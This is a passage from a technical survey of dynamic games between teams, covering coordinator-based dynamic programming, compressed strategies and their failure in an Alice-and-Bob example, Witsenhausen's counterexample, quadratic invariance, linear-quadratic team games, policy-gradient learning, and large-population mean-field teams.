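Treating a team as a single player makes the problem easier to state, but the coordinator may have an enormous number of choices. A member whose private information can take $k$ values and who has $m$ actions has $m^k$ deterministic prescriptions. A car that remembers ten binary observations has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible private histories, so with two actions it has $2^{1024}$ deterministic prescriptions, a number with 309 digits.

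The beliefs are also hard to handle because each is a list of probabilities that can take infinitely many values. Kartik and colleagues therefore propose an approximate method that works backward from the last stage. At each stage, they choose a sample of beliefs, solve the min-max problem at each one, and fit a smooth function, such as a neural network, to the results. They then use this function as the future cost when they solve the previous stage.

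Kartik and colleagues could sample beliefs uniformly for the attack-and-defence game because the belief covers only the game's four states. This quickly becomes impractical in larger games. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 286 possible beliefs over four outcomes, about 3.3 million over 16 and about 1.1 billion over 32. Each belief requires solving a separate min-max problem at every stage. Kartik and colleagues expect that guaranteeing a given level of accuracy would usually require a prohibitively large sample, and they make no claim about their method's accuracy.

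Solvers for ordinary POMDPs reduce this burden by concentrating on selected beliefs, but they rely on properties such as convexity of the value function. Kartik and Nayyar prove that the value functions are piecewise linear and convex when one of two individual players knows everything. The value function of the attack-and-defence game, however, is neither convex nor concave, so those solvers would need changes to handle it.

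Solving the min-max problem at each belief can also introduce errors. One general method adjusts Team 1's prescriptions to lower the cost and Team 2's to raise it, but it can stop at a local optimum. If it misses Team 2's most harmful reply, it underestimates the worst-case cost of Team 1's strategy.

This danger is smaller when only Team 1's prescriptions affect the belief. Team 2's prescriptions then influence future beliefs only through the common information they generate, and the expected cost is linear in the probabilities of Team 2's joint actions. Team 2 therefore always has a best reply that is deterministic, and a computer can find it by checking a finite list of prescriptions. If Team 2 has no private information, the list contains just its joint actions, of which the attacker has three.

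The search over Team 1's prescriptions is still difficult, but if it misses the best one, the computed cost will be too high. Apart from errors in the fitted functions, the estimate of 65.2 for the attack-and-defence game can therefore only overstate the cost Team 1 can guarantee.

Carminati and colleagues apply the same approach to game trees, representing each team as one perfect-recall player who chooses prescriptions. *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (2026) points out that the approach is hard to use when shared beliefs are unavailable. Such beliefs generally require common observations or public signals, which robots with limited communication may not have. Each robot may then have to estimate the state from its private observations.

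## How much of the past can a team ignore?

A strategy that uses everything a player knows becomes harder to compute and store with each stage. Suppose two fleets of two cars compete, each car has two actions, and everyone sees all past actions. Each stage has 16 possible joint actions, so after ten stages there are $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible public records. Such a strategy needs an instruction for each one.

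In Kartik and colleagues' work, the coordinators replace this record with a belief, but the belief can depend on the rivals' prescriptions, which real players never see. Tang and colleagues looked for summaries that real teams can calculate and use in equilibrium, including in games that are not zero-sum.

### Teams that share what they see after a delay

In their model, the state of team $i$ is a list of its members' local states, such as the positions of the cars in a fleet, and it changes according to

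$$x^i_{t+1} = f^i_t(x^i_t, u_t, w^i_t).$$

Here $u_t$ lists the actions of all players on all teams, and the noise $w^i_t$ is independent across teams. Rivals therefore influence a team's state only through their actions, which everyone sees. Everyone also sees a noisy public signal about each team's state after every stage. A team's reward may depend on all the states and actions. The horizon and all the sets are finite.

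Teammates learn each other's local states $d$ stages late. At time $t$, a team's coordinator therefore knows the public record of actions and signals, its members' local states up to time $t-d$, and its own past prescriptions. Only the member itself knows its more recent states. Unlike the coordinators of Kartik and colleagues, this coordinator has information that its team shares and its rivals lack, and its rivals cannot see its prescriptions. It can also draw a whole list of prescriptions at random, which lets the team randomise jointly. Team Nash equilibria then correspond to Nash equilibria between the coordinators. Because the coordinators forget nothing, Kuhn's theorem lets them randomise stage by stage instead of drawing a complete plan before play.

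### Remembering the rule behind an action

With a delay of one, the coordinator knows all local states up to the previous stage. It can predict the current states from that stage's states and actions, so it can forget its old prescriptions.

With a delay of two, a team doesn't yet know the previous stage's states. The actions from that stage give information about those states, but only to someone who remembers the rule used to choose the actions, as in the variant of the Guessing Game with cards.

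The coordinator doesn't need to remember the whole rule, however. Suppose a car's local state is whether its street is clear or jammed, and the delay is two. At time 9, the coordinator gives the car this prescription:

| | Clear at time 9 | Jammed at time 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear at time 8 | Stay | Turn |
| Jammed at time 8 | Turn | Turn |

The car turns. At time 10, the coordinator learns whether the street was clear or jammed at time 8. If it was clear, the turn shows that the street was jammed at time 9. If it was jammed, the car would have turned anyway, so the turn gives no information about time 9. In both cases, only one row of the table still matters.

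That row is a *partially realised prescription*, a past prescription with the states the coordinator has since learned filled in. If the car had ten possible local states, the full table would have 100 entries and the row only 10. For longer delays, the coordinator keeps its last $d-1$ prescriptions and shortens each in this way. If the delay is three, then at time 10 the coordinator reduces the prescription from time 9 to a rule about the states at times 8 and 9, and the prescription from time 8 to a rule about the state at time 8.

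The *sufficient private information* of team $i$'s coordinator is

$$s^i_t = (x^i_{t-d},\, \varphi^i_t),$$

where $\varphi^i_t$ is the list of partially realised prescriptions. The coordinator can drop local states from before time $t-d$, because $x^i_{t-d}$ already includes everything from them that helps predict the future. When new reports arrive, it fills them into the old rules and adds its latest prescription.

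This summary does not grow over time. For two cars with two local states and two actions each, and a delay of two, there are four possible values of $x^i_{t-2}$ and 16 pairs of rows, so at most 64 combinations. By time 10, the cars could have reported 65,536 different histories of local states, not counting the coordinator's past prescriptions.

### Why a team can forget its private history

Tang and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which each coordinator uses only its sufficient private information and the public record. Equilibria of this kind produce the same set of payoffs as the full set of team Nash equilibria.

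The proof replaces old secrets with fresh random draws. Suppose a fleet goes north today if one of its streets was jammed a month ago. The old jam no longer affects the fleet's earnings, but it may still help to make the fleet unpredictable. The coordinator can instead send the fleet north at random, with the probability that the old jam occurred given the public record and the coordinator's sufficient private information. The fleet then goes north as often as before in every situation that affects its rewards. Today's direction no longer depends on the old jam itself, but no stage's reward depends on both.

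This replacement could change the outcome if a rival had private information about the old jam and could use it to predict the fleet's direction under the old rule. The model excludes this possibility because each team's state depends only on its own past, the public actions and independent noise, so the teams' private information is independent once the public record is known. The model therefore does not cover two fleets that privately observe different parts of the same traffic jam.

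Replacing one team's strategy in this way leaves every team's payoff unchanged, whatever the other teams do. One can therefore replace the strategies in any equilibrium one team at a time without giving anyone a reason to deviate.

The prescriptions can be simpler if teammates' local states and the signals about them evolve independently given the public actions. Each member then needs only its current local state, rather than its last $d$ states, because it can learn nothing more about its teammates from the older ones. With a delay of three, ten local states and two actions, this cuts the number of deterministic prescriptions per member from $2^{1000}$ to $2^{10}$.

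### Replacing the public record with a belief

The public record still grows, so Tang and colleagues replace it with a belief about every coordinator's sufficient private information, together with the actions from the last $d$ stages and the public signals from the last $d-1$. A *compressed strategy* uses only this public summary and the coordinator's own sufficient private information.

The summary includes recent actions because a belief alone can fail after a deviation. Suppose the delay is one and everyone expects a car never to turn on a clear street, but it turns anyway. After seeing the turn, the others are certain the street was jammed. The car's own coordinator knows the street was clear, but cannot use Bayes' rule to predict its next state from a belief that gives a clear street probability zero. If the coordinator remembers the action, it can predict the next state directly from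 the transition rule.

The coordinators calculate the belief with an agreed update rule, which applies Bayes' rule to the strategies they expect each other to use. If all the other coordinators use compressed strategies based on this rule, a coordinator can respond optimally with one too. The others' choices depend only on the public summary and their own sufficient private information, so the coordinator can predict them without the rest of the public record. If the coordinator deviates, the others will hold wrong beliefs about it, but it can still calculate those beliefs.

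A team can therefore always respond optimally to compressed strategies with a compressed strategy of its own. But an equilibrium may require a particular one of several optimal responses, and that response may not be possible with a compressed strategy.

### Alice and Bob

Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-stage zero-sum game between two individuals, Alice and Bob. Alice privately sees a state that is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and either keeps it or flips its sign. Bob sees which she does, but never sees the state. If Alice keeps it, Bob pays her a bonus, which can be any amount between 0 and $1/3$. Take it to be $1/6$. Nothing happens at the second stage. At the third stage, Bob chooses left or right and pays Alice the following amount:

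| Final state | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $1$ | 2 | 0 |

If Bob believes that the final state is 1 with probability $\pi$, he expects to lose $2\pi$ by playing left and $1-\pi$ by playing right. He is indifferent when $\pi = 1/3$.

In equilibrium, Alice flips an initial state of $-1$ with probability $1/3$ and keeps an initial state of $1$ with probability $1/3$, so the final state is $1$ with probability $1/3$ in either case. By Bayes' rule, Bob then believes the final state is $1$ with probability $1/3$ whether he has seen her keep the state or flip it, so he is willing to choose either side.

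Alice will randomise only if keeping and flipping pay her the same. Let $k$ be the probability that Bob chooses left after she keeps the state, and $f$ the probability that he does so after she flips it. The two conditions are

$$2f = \tfrac16 + (1-k) \quad\text{if the initial state is } -1,$$

$$\tfrac16 + 2k = 1-f \quad\text{if the initial state is } 1.$$

The only solution is $f = 1/2$ and $k = 1/6$, which gives Alice an expected total of $3/4$. Bob has to choose left three times as often after a flip to offset the bonus for keeping the state. Tang and colleagues prove that the game has no other equilibrium.

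Bob cannot do this with a compressed strategy. Both of Alice's actions lead to the same belief, and with a delay of one the public summary contains only the actions from the previous stage. Because the second stage is idle, the summary no longer includes Alice's action when Bob moves, so he has to choose left with the same probability in both cases. The first condition would require that probability to be $7/18$ and the second $5/18$. If Bob chose left with probability $1/3$, for example, Alice would always keep the state and expect $5/6$. The final state would then be 1 with probability $1/2$, so Bob would do better by always choosing right. The game therefore has no equilibrium in compressed strategies.

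Forgetting Alice's action also weakens Bob's guarantee. He can hold his expected payment to $3/4$ if he remembers it, but only to $29/36$, or about 0.81, if he ignores it. Alice can compress without weakening her guarantee. Because Bob has no private information, the dynamic program of Kartik and colleagues gives her a strategy that guarantees $3/4$.

In this example, a slight change to Alice's strategy gives an approximate equilibrium. Suppose she flips $-1$ with probability 0.34 instead of $1/3$. Bob's belief becomes about 0.338 after a flip and 0.336 after a keep, so his summary now differs between the two histories. He can choose left with probability $1/2$ in one case and $1/6$ in the other. Alice is still indifferent between her actions, and Bob could save only about 0.004 by always choosing right. Tang and colleagues leave open whether approximate equilibria of this kind exist in general.

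Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had earlier found a similar failure in games whose players have fixed private characteristics. The game of Alice and Bob also disproved a conjecture that a closely related kind of compressed equilibrium always exists in games between individuals.

### Searching for a compressed equilibrium

When a compressed equilibrium does exist, one may be able to find it by working backwards from the last stage. After the last stage, all future payoffs are zero. At each earlier stage $t$, the procedure of Tang and colleagues treats every possible public summary $b_t$ separately:

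1. Propose a rule for updating the beliefs in $b_t$ after this stage's actions and signals.
2. Set up a one-stage game in which each coordinator knows its own $s^i_t$, uses $b_t$ to estimate what the others know, and chooses prescriptions. Its payoff is
$$r^i_t(x_t,u_t) + V^i_{t+1}(b_{t+1}, s^i_{t+1}),$$
which is today's reward plus the expected future payoff from the next summary and its own next private information.
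3. Find an equilibrium of this game.
4. Check that the proposed update rule agrees with Bayes' rule when the coordinators play this equilibrium. If it does not, try another rule or another equilibrium.
5. Record each coordinator's expected payoff as $V^i_t(b_t, s^i_t)$ for use at the previous stage.

If every stage has a solution, the resulting strategies form an equilibrium of the whole game. Solving a stage is difficult because the update rule determines the payoffs of the one-stage game, and the equilibrium of that game determines which update rule is correct, so the procedure must find both at once.

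In the game of Alice and Bob, this is impossible. At the third stage, Bob chooses left if his belief is below $1/3$ and right if it is above. If his belief is exactly $1/3$, the procedure must fix a single probability that he chooses left. When the final state is 1, Alice's payoff from the third stage drops from 2 to 0 as Bob's belief rises past $1/3$. If Bob randomizes at $1/3$, her payoff can lie in between. But Alice needs two different probabilities of left at that same belief, so the first stage has no solution whichever one the procedure fixes.

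The one-stage equilibrium must specify an optimal choice for every value of a coordinator's private information, even values that the others consider impossible. A coordinator that deviated earlier may have such information and still want to act well. In a preprint of their paper, Tang and colleagues show that the procedure's solutions can therefore satisfy a stricter standard called *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Under this standard, each coordinator's strategy must remain optimal after every history, given its beliefs, so the equilibrium cannot rely on threats that a team would not want to carry out. The result requires beliefs to give positive probability only to private information that could have occurred under some strategy, given the public record.

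### Games where a compressed equilibrium always exists

Tang and colleagues identify two classes of games in which the procedure always has a solution. In both, teams have no reason to worry about what their actions reveal to other teams.

In games with *signalling-neutral teams*, revealing information to other teams makes no difference to a team's own payoff. Suppose a team of snowploughs affects a taxi fleet, but nothing the taxis do affects the ploughs. The taxi fleet may learn about road conditions by watching the ploughs, but it cannot use this knowledge to help or hurt them. One can therefore solve the ploughs' problem first and then the taxi fleet's.

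Teams that do affect each other can also be signalling-neutral if they are *public*, meaning that everyone can work out a team's state at each stage from that stage's public signal and actions. A public team's actions reveal only what everyone will soon know anyway. Tang and colleagues prove that, for a delay of one, a compressed equilibrium exists if every group of teams that influence each other, directly or through other teams, consists only of public teams.

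This condition is hard for direct competitors to meet. If each team's actions affect the other's rewards, both teams must be public, so their only secrets are their current local states. Alice and Bob do not meet the condition, because each affects the other's payoff and Alice's state stays hidden.

The other class has *signalling-free equilibria*, in which teams act only on public beliefs and ignore their private information. It allows any delay but requires three conditions:

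- No team's actions affect the states.
- No team's actions affect the public signals.
- A team's reward does not depend on its own state, although it may depend on the other teams' states and on everyone's actions.

For example, each company might privately measure demand in a district that only its rival serves. These measurements do not change the value of the company's own actions, and it learns nothing from them about the other team's state beyond the public record. If the rival ignores its private information, the company loses nothing by ignoring its own. Each stage then reduces to a finite game with a known public belief, and this game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

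### Hidden actions and other summaries

A public record of everyone's actions is a strong assumption. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) drops it for games between individuals. Players may see the state only through noise, and private parts of the state may influence each other. A similar backward procedure still works if each step has a solution, even if the players have no common observations. The paper gives an example in which a compressed equilibrium exists, but existence is not guaranteed in general.

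*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024) studies two properties of summaries that do guarantee an equilibrium. It considers summaries that players calculate by a fixed rule, whatever strategies they expect. Summaries are *mutually sufficient* if each player can respond optimally using only its own summary when the others use theirs. There is then at least one equilibrium in which every player uses only its summary. A player's summary is *unilaterally sufficient* if it contains everything the player needs, whatever strategies the others use. If every player has such a summary, using only the summaries preserves all the equilibrium payoffs. Both results hold for *sequential equilibria*, a refinement of Nash equilibrium in which strategies must remain optimal after unexpected moves.

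Bob's belief fails the fixed-rule requirement because calculating it depends on the strategy he expects Alice to use. A coordinator's sufficient private information meets the requirement because the coordinator always fills in and shortens its past prescriptions in the same way. Tang and Subramanian (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, study compression in games where one player chooses what to reveal to another.

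In some games, perhaps no finite summary of the past is enough. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) studies two players who control the same system but see it through separate noisy measurements. Each player has to estimate the state, the other's estimate of the state, the other's estimate of that estimate, and so on. Even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, equilibrium strategies appear to need infinitely many dimensions in general.

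## When are linear strategies enough?

Much of this complexity disappears in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided the players observe enough. In these games, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the actions and some noise. The costs are squares, such as the squared distance of a car from its target. A strategy is *linear* if each action is a weighted sum of what the player has observed. Such a strategy is a table of weights, and a computer can often find an equilibrium by solving matrix equations.

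### Two players who see the state

In the standard two-player game in continuous time, the state changes at the rate $\dot x = Ax + B_1u + B_2v$. Player 1 chooses $u$ to minimise, and Player 2 chooses $v$ to maximise, the cost

$$J = \int_0^T \left(x^\top M x + u^\top R_1 u - v^\top R_2 v\right)dt + x(T)^\top M_T\, x(T).$$

The solution, which *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) reviews, depends on a single matrix $P(t)$. One finds it by solving the *Riccati equation*

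$$-\dot P = A^\top P + PA + M - P\left(B_1R_1^{-1}B_1^\top - B_2R_2^{-1}B_2^\top\right)P$$

backwards from $P(T) = M_T$. The equilibrium strategies are $u = -R_1^{-1}B_1^\top P x$ and $v = R_2^{-1}B_2^\top P x$, and the value is $x(0)^\top P(0)\,x(0)$. An equilibrium of a zero-sum game like this one is also called a *saddle point*. The equation has no solution if Player 2's actions are too cheap for the length of the game. For example, if $\dot x = u + 2v$, both actions have unit weight and the only other cost is $x(T)^2$, then $P(0) = 1/(1-3T)$, which grows without limit as $T$ approaches $1/3$.

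### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that linear strategies can fail even for a single team of two, with no opponent. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, give figures for the standard version. A point starts at a random position $x_0$, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 5. The first controller sees $x_0$ and moves the point by $u_1$. The second sees the new position only through noise with standard deviation 1, and then moves the point again. The team's penalty is $0.04\,u_1^2$ plus the square of the final position, so the size of the second move adds nothing to it.

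If the second controller also knew $x_0$, it could work out the new position and bring the point to zero, and the team's loss would be zero. Without that knowledge, the loss is about 0.9615 if the first controller does nothing, and 1 if it moves the point all the way to zero. The best linear strategies give a loss of 0.96, barely lower than when the first controller does nothing.

A nonlinear strategy costs less than half as much. The first controller moves the point to $4$ if it started on the positive side and to $-4$ otherwise, which costs about 0.363 on average. This move serves as a signal to the second controller, which now only has to tell two distant points apart and chooses the wrong one about once in 30,000 times. The total cost is below 0.3742, and adjusting the two points reduces it to about 0.3648.

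Linear strategies also fail for ordinary parameter values. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, found exactly when linear strategies are optimal. If the starting position has a standard deviation of 5, they are optimal only if the first controller's moves cost at least about $3.92\,u_1^2$, which is 98 times as much as in the standard version. If the starting position's standard deviation is at most half that of the noise, they are optimal whatever the moves cost. When linear strategies are not optimal, the ratio of new to old position under the first controller's best rule doesn't approach a limit as the starting position moves farther out. No formula built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can describe such a rule exactly.

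Even the best linear strategy can be hard to find. In the standard version, the first controller does equally well by cancelling about 4 per cent of the starting position or about 96 per cent. Both give a cost of 0.96, while cancelling half gives 1.11. The cost is therefore not convex in the weights, and a search that only moves downhill can get stuck at a local minimum. With three controllers in a row, Zhu and Başar found three local minima. In the lowest, the first two controllers share the signalling. But if the variance of the starting position falls from 25 to below about 21.9, or rises above about 28.2, a different minimum becomes the lowest and the best weights change abruptly.

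### What quadratic invariance restores

Ho and Chu found a condition under which team members have no reason to signal. Information is *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action affects what a second member observes, the second also knows everything the first knew when it acted. Linear strategies are then optimal for a team with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, as Lu and Li recall. Witsenhausen's team fails the condition because the second controller does not know $x_0$.

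*Quadratic invariance*, which Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall introduced in 2006, turns a similar idea into a test on matrices. Put the states from all stages into one long vector $\mathbf{x}$ and all the team's actions into another, $\mathbf{u}$. Then

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}^\circ + G\mathbf{u}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^\circ$ is the *uncontrolled path*, the course the system would take if nobody acted, and $G$ describes how each action changes later states. A linear strategy is a matrix $K$ with $\mathbf{u} = K\mathbf{x}$. An entry of $K$ must be zero if the member taking that action does not see that part of the state in time. $\mathcal S$ is the set of matrices with these zeros.

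The search over $K$ is awkward because actions change the states that later actions respond to. The result is $\mathbf{x} = (I - GK)^{-1}\mathbf{x}^\circ$, and the inverse can destroy convexity. Suppose the team instead bases its actions on the uncontrolled path, so that $\mathbf{u} = Q\mathbf{x}^\circ$. Then $\mathbf{x} = (I + GQ)\mathbf{x}^\circ$, and the cost is a convex quadratic function of $Q$. Every $K$ has an equivalent $Q$, but the conversion may put nonzero weights where the members lack information. Quadratic invariance rules this out by requiring

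$$KGK \in \mathcal S \quad\text{for every } K \in \mathcal S.$$

The product represents a chain of influence in which one member sees part of the state and acts, the action changes a later part, and a second member sees that change. The condition requires the second member to see the original part too. Members can then subtract the effects of their teammates' actions and recover the parts of the uncontrolled path they need.

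### The condition for two teams

Colombino, Smith and Summers (2016), in *Mutually Quadratically Invariant Information Structures in Two-Team Stochastic Dynamic Games*, extend this test to two teams. With $\mathbf{v}$ for Team 2's actions, the system becomes $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}^\circ + G_1\mathbf{u} + G_2\mathbf{v}$. The teams' information structures are *mutually quadratically invariant* if, for all $K_1 \in \mathcal S_1$ and $K_2 \in \mathcal S_2$,

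$$K_1G_1K_1,\; K_1G_2K_2 \in \mathcal S_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_2G_1K_1,\; K_2G_2K_2 \in \mathcal S_2.$$

The terms $K_1G_1K_1$ and $K_2G_2K_2$ give the earlier condition for each team separately. The mixed terms require that if a member of Team 1 sees a part of the state that a rival's action has changed, it also sees whatever information the rival used to choose that action. This is a strong requirement, because opponents usually want to keep such information secret. Together, these conditions are the same as requiring quadratic invariance for a single team that makes both sides' decisions. They remove any reason to use the system to signal to teammates or deceive opponents.

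Equilibrium strategies then come from a detour through the uncontrolled path:

1. Let both teams choose *disturbance-feedforward* strategies, $\mathbf{u} = Q_1\mathbf{x}^\circ$ and $\mathbf{v} = Q_2\mathbf{x}^\circ$. Nobody's actions affect $\mathbf{x}^\circ$, so this is a static game. If the penalties on actions are large enough, it has a unique equilibrium in linear strategies, which one finds by solving linear equations.
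2. Convert the solution into *state-feedback* strategies, which respond to the actual state:
$$\begin{bmatrix}K_1\\K_2\end{bmatrix} = \left(I + \begin{bmatrix}Q_1\\Q_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}G_1 & G_2\end{bmatrix}\right)^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}Q_1\\Q_2\end{bmatrix}.$$
3. Use mutual quadratic invariance to conclude that $K_1$ and $K_2$ have zeros in all the required places.

In the static zero-sum game, neither team needs a shared coin. If Team 1's members used one, each could instead play its average action over the coin's outcomes, without any new information. Team 1's cost is convex in its joint action, so this change cannot raise that cost.

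The conversion leaves the course of play unchanged, but it changes what happens when a team deviates. In the feedforward game, Team 2's actions depend only on the noise and the starting state, so they stay the same if Team 1 deviates. In the feedback game, Team 1's deviation changes the state, so Team 2's actions change even though its rule doesn't. An equilibrium of the feedforward game might therefore not be an equilibrium of the feedback game.

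This is not a problem in zero-sum games. At the feedforward equilibrium, a small change in either $Q_1$ or $Q_2$ has no first-order effect on the cost. Because one team minimizes the same cost that the other maximizes, small changes in both matrices together also have no first-order effect, and both matrices do change when a team changes its feedback rule. Colombino and colleagues conclude that if the game has a saddle point in linear state-feedback strategies, it is unique and the conversion finds it, but they do not prove that one always exists.

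When a linear saddle point exists, it remains a saddle point even if the teams may use nonlinear strategies. Once Team 2's linear strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the dynamics, and Team 1 faces an ordinary one-team problem. The mixed conditions ensure that this problem is quadratically invariant, so no nonlinear strategy does better than Team 1's best linear one. The same argument applies to Team 2. The game may also have nonlinear saddle points, but all saddle points have the same value.

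### How much the information structure matters

Colombino and colleagues illustrate the method with two connected stores of goods. Player 1 can transfer an amount $u$ from the first store to the second, and Player 2 can discard an amount $v$ from the second:

$$x_1' = x_1 - u + w_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + u - v + w_2.$$

The noise terms have variance 1, and amounts can be negative. Over ten stages, Player 1 minimises and Player 2 maximises the expected sum of $2x_1^2 + u^2 - x_2^2 - 2v^2$, so each player wants their own stock and actions to be close to zero and their rival's to be far from zero.

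| What the players see | Equilibrium cost |
|---|---|
| Both see both stores | −1.58 |
| Each sees its own store now and the other store one stage late | −10.02 |
| Player 1 sees only its own store, Player 2 sees both | 0.00 |

Player 1 loses 1.58 by not seeing the second store. The delay takes information from both players, but it hurts Player 2 far more. Player 1 can make transfers that Player 2 cannot yet see or offset, which greatly increases the variation in the second store. Player 1 loses something by making these larger transfers, but less than it gains.

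All three structures are mutually quadratically invariant. The condition would fail if Player 2 saw only the second store and Player 1 saw both. Player 1's transfers would then depend on the first store and change the second, so Player 2 would see their effects without seeing the first store. Since each side has only one member, the example measures the effect of information gaps between opponents but not between teammates.

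### Why the method fails outside zero-sum games

Colombino and colleagues also give a two-stage game in which the conversion fails, even though both players see everything. The state follows $x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 0.4u(t) + 0.1v(t) + w(t)$. Player 1 wants to keep $x^2 + u^2 + v^2$ small, while Player 2 wants to keep $70x^2 + u^2 + v^2$ small. The feedforward equilibrium converts into these rules:

| | First stage | Second stage |
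|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | $u = -0.68x$ | $u = -0.43x$ |
| Player 2 | $v = -11.89x$ | $v = -7.53x$ |

Player 1's expected cost is 220. If Player 1 changes its first rule to $u = -1.853x$ while Player 2's rules stay the same, that cost falls to 206.1, so the converted strategies are not an equilibrium.

Player 1 gains from a stronger first push because it brings the state closer to zero, so Player 2 takes a smaller action at the second stage. The expected cost of that action to Player 1 drops from about 73 to 57, while the stronger push adds only about 3 to Player 1's cost. In the feedforward game, Player 2's second action would not respond to the push. A similar difference separates *open-loop* equilibria, in which players observe only the initial state, from *feedback* equilibria, in which they observe the current one. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats these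 as two extremes of a wider range of information structures.

### Private measurements

The results for mutually quadratically invariant teams assume that members see parts of the state exactly. If two opponents instead have private, noisy measurements, how well each can estimate the state depends on the other's strategy, so one cannot solve the estimation problem first and then the control problem. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) point out in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* that linear strategies are not optimal in general either.

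One approach still uses linear strategies to keep the problem tractable. Each player keeps one estimate of the state, responds linearly to it, and assumes that the opponent has the same estimate. The algorithm alternates between a forward pass, which calculates how the estimates evolve under the current strategies, and a backward pass, which improves the strategies given those estimates. It seeks an approximate equilibrium among strategies of this limited kind. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) shows that, for quadratic costs and under certain conditions, common information methods can identify a unique equilibrium in some two-player games with private information.

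### Linear strategies for teams with many members

When strategies can use the states of all members, one can find a feedback equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game by working backwards from the last stage. *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents* (uz Zaman, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) does this for any number of competing teams. Each member's state depends linearly on its previous state, its team's average state and the actions of all the teams. Each team is penalized for its members' squared distances from the team average, for the square of that average, and for its actions.

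If the teams are infinitely large, the game splits in two. Write $\bar x$ for the averages and $x - \bar x$ for the members' deviations from them. The deviations average out to zero, so the cost has no terms that mix the two parts. Each part is a game with one player per team. Its solution comes from *coupled Riccati equations*, which have one matrix for each team, and each team's matrix depends on the others' strategies. The equilibrium strategy of team $i$ is

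$$u^i = -K^i(x - \bar x) - \bar K^i \bar x.$$

The equilibrium exists and is unique if certain matrices are invertible. When the teams are finite, the most a team can gain by deviating from its equilibrium strategy shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the size of the smallest team.

This model treats all members of a team alike. Xu, Gou and Huang (2025), in *Linear-quadratic stochastic nonzero-sum differential games between graphon teams*, let the strength of influence vary between pairs of teammates. They study two teams, each with a continuum of members, in continuous time. They treat each team as a single player with an infinite-dimensional state, and the matrices in the coupled Riccati equations become operators on functions. Strategies may depend on the noise affecting every member of both teams, so signalling plays no part here either.

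### Learning the weights

If the teams do not know the dynamics, they can try to learn the weights from experience. A *policy-gradient* method perturbs the weights slightly, measures how the cost changes, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This can work well in two-player zero-sum games. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, 2019) proves convergence to the equilibrium for a version in which one player leads and the other follows.

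Policy gradient is less reliable in non-zero-sum games. Mazumdar (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, constructs many games in which it fails to converge to the equilibrium, even if it starts nearby. In simulations, the players' weights cycled, and their averages over time were not an equilibrium either.

The algorithm of uz Zaman and colleagues avoids this by learning one stage at a time. It starts with the last stage, lets every team adjust its weights there until they settle, freezes them, and moves back one stage. With the later weights fixed, each team's cost is a quadratic function of its current weights. The teams update independently, and the error at each stage shrinks by a constant factor per step if

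$$\sigma(R^i_t) \;\ge\; \sqrt{2m(N-1)}\;\|B_t\|^2\,\|P^i_{t+1}\|.$$

Here $\sigma(R^i_t)$ measures the penalty on team $i$'s own actions, $\|B_t\|$ is the largest effect any team's actions have on the state, and $P^i_{t+1}$ is the matrix of team $i$'s future costs. There are $N$ teams, and each member's state has $m$ dimensions. The condition requires each team's own penalty to be large compared with the effect of the others' choices. It becomes harder to meet as the number of teams grows. The square root is about 1.4 for two teams with one-dimensional states, and about 5.7 for nine teams with two-dimensional states.

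In a test with two teams of 1,000 members and two stages, the algorithm approached the equilibrium, while a version that learned all stages at once was slower and more erratic. With three, six and nine teams over three stages, the algorithm's error fell steadily. One rival method settled away from the equilibrium when there were only three or six teams, and another overshot as the number of teams grew. These comparisons used exact gradients, so they do not measure how well the methods work with noisy data. The algorithm also has to start each stage from randomly chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a real system.

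## What happens when the teams are very large?

If each of 100 cars can be in the north or the south, the fleet has $2^{100}$ arrangements, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. But if the cars are interchangeable, only the number in the north matters, which leaves 101 possibilities. The *mean field* of a team is the distribution of its members over their possible individual states, here the fractions of the fleet in the north and the south.

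Large numbers also remove most of the randomness in the outcome. *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras, 2023) describes a game in which a Blue team and a Red team move between two nodes. Blue wants as many members as possible at node 2, and a Blue member is more likely to get there from node 1 if Blue outnumbers Red at node 1. From the starting position, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.625. If Blue has two members and both try, both succeed with probability 0.39, one succeeds with probability 0.47, and neither does with probability 0.14. If 10,000 members try from the same position, the fraction that succeeds has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, and in the infinite limit the fraction is exactly 62.5 per cent.

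### Why strategies must respond to the distributions

*Mean-field games* use this simplification for large crowds of selfish players. A driver choosing a route to work can treat the traffic as fixed, because one car hardly affects it. One can therefore calculate the equilibrium traffic in advance, so each driver needs to know only their own state.

Planning against a predicted distribution doesn't work for competing teams, because a whole team may deviate. If every Red car changes its route, the traffic changes too, and a Blue plan based on the predicted traffic may be useless. Blue's strategy therefore has to respond to the distributions its members observe, as Guan and colleagues explain.

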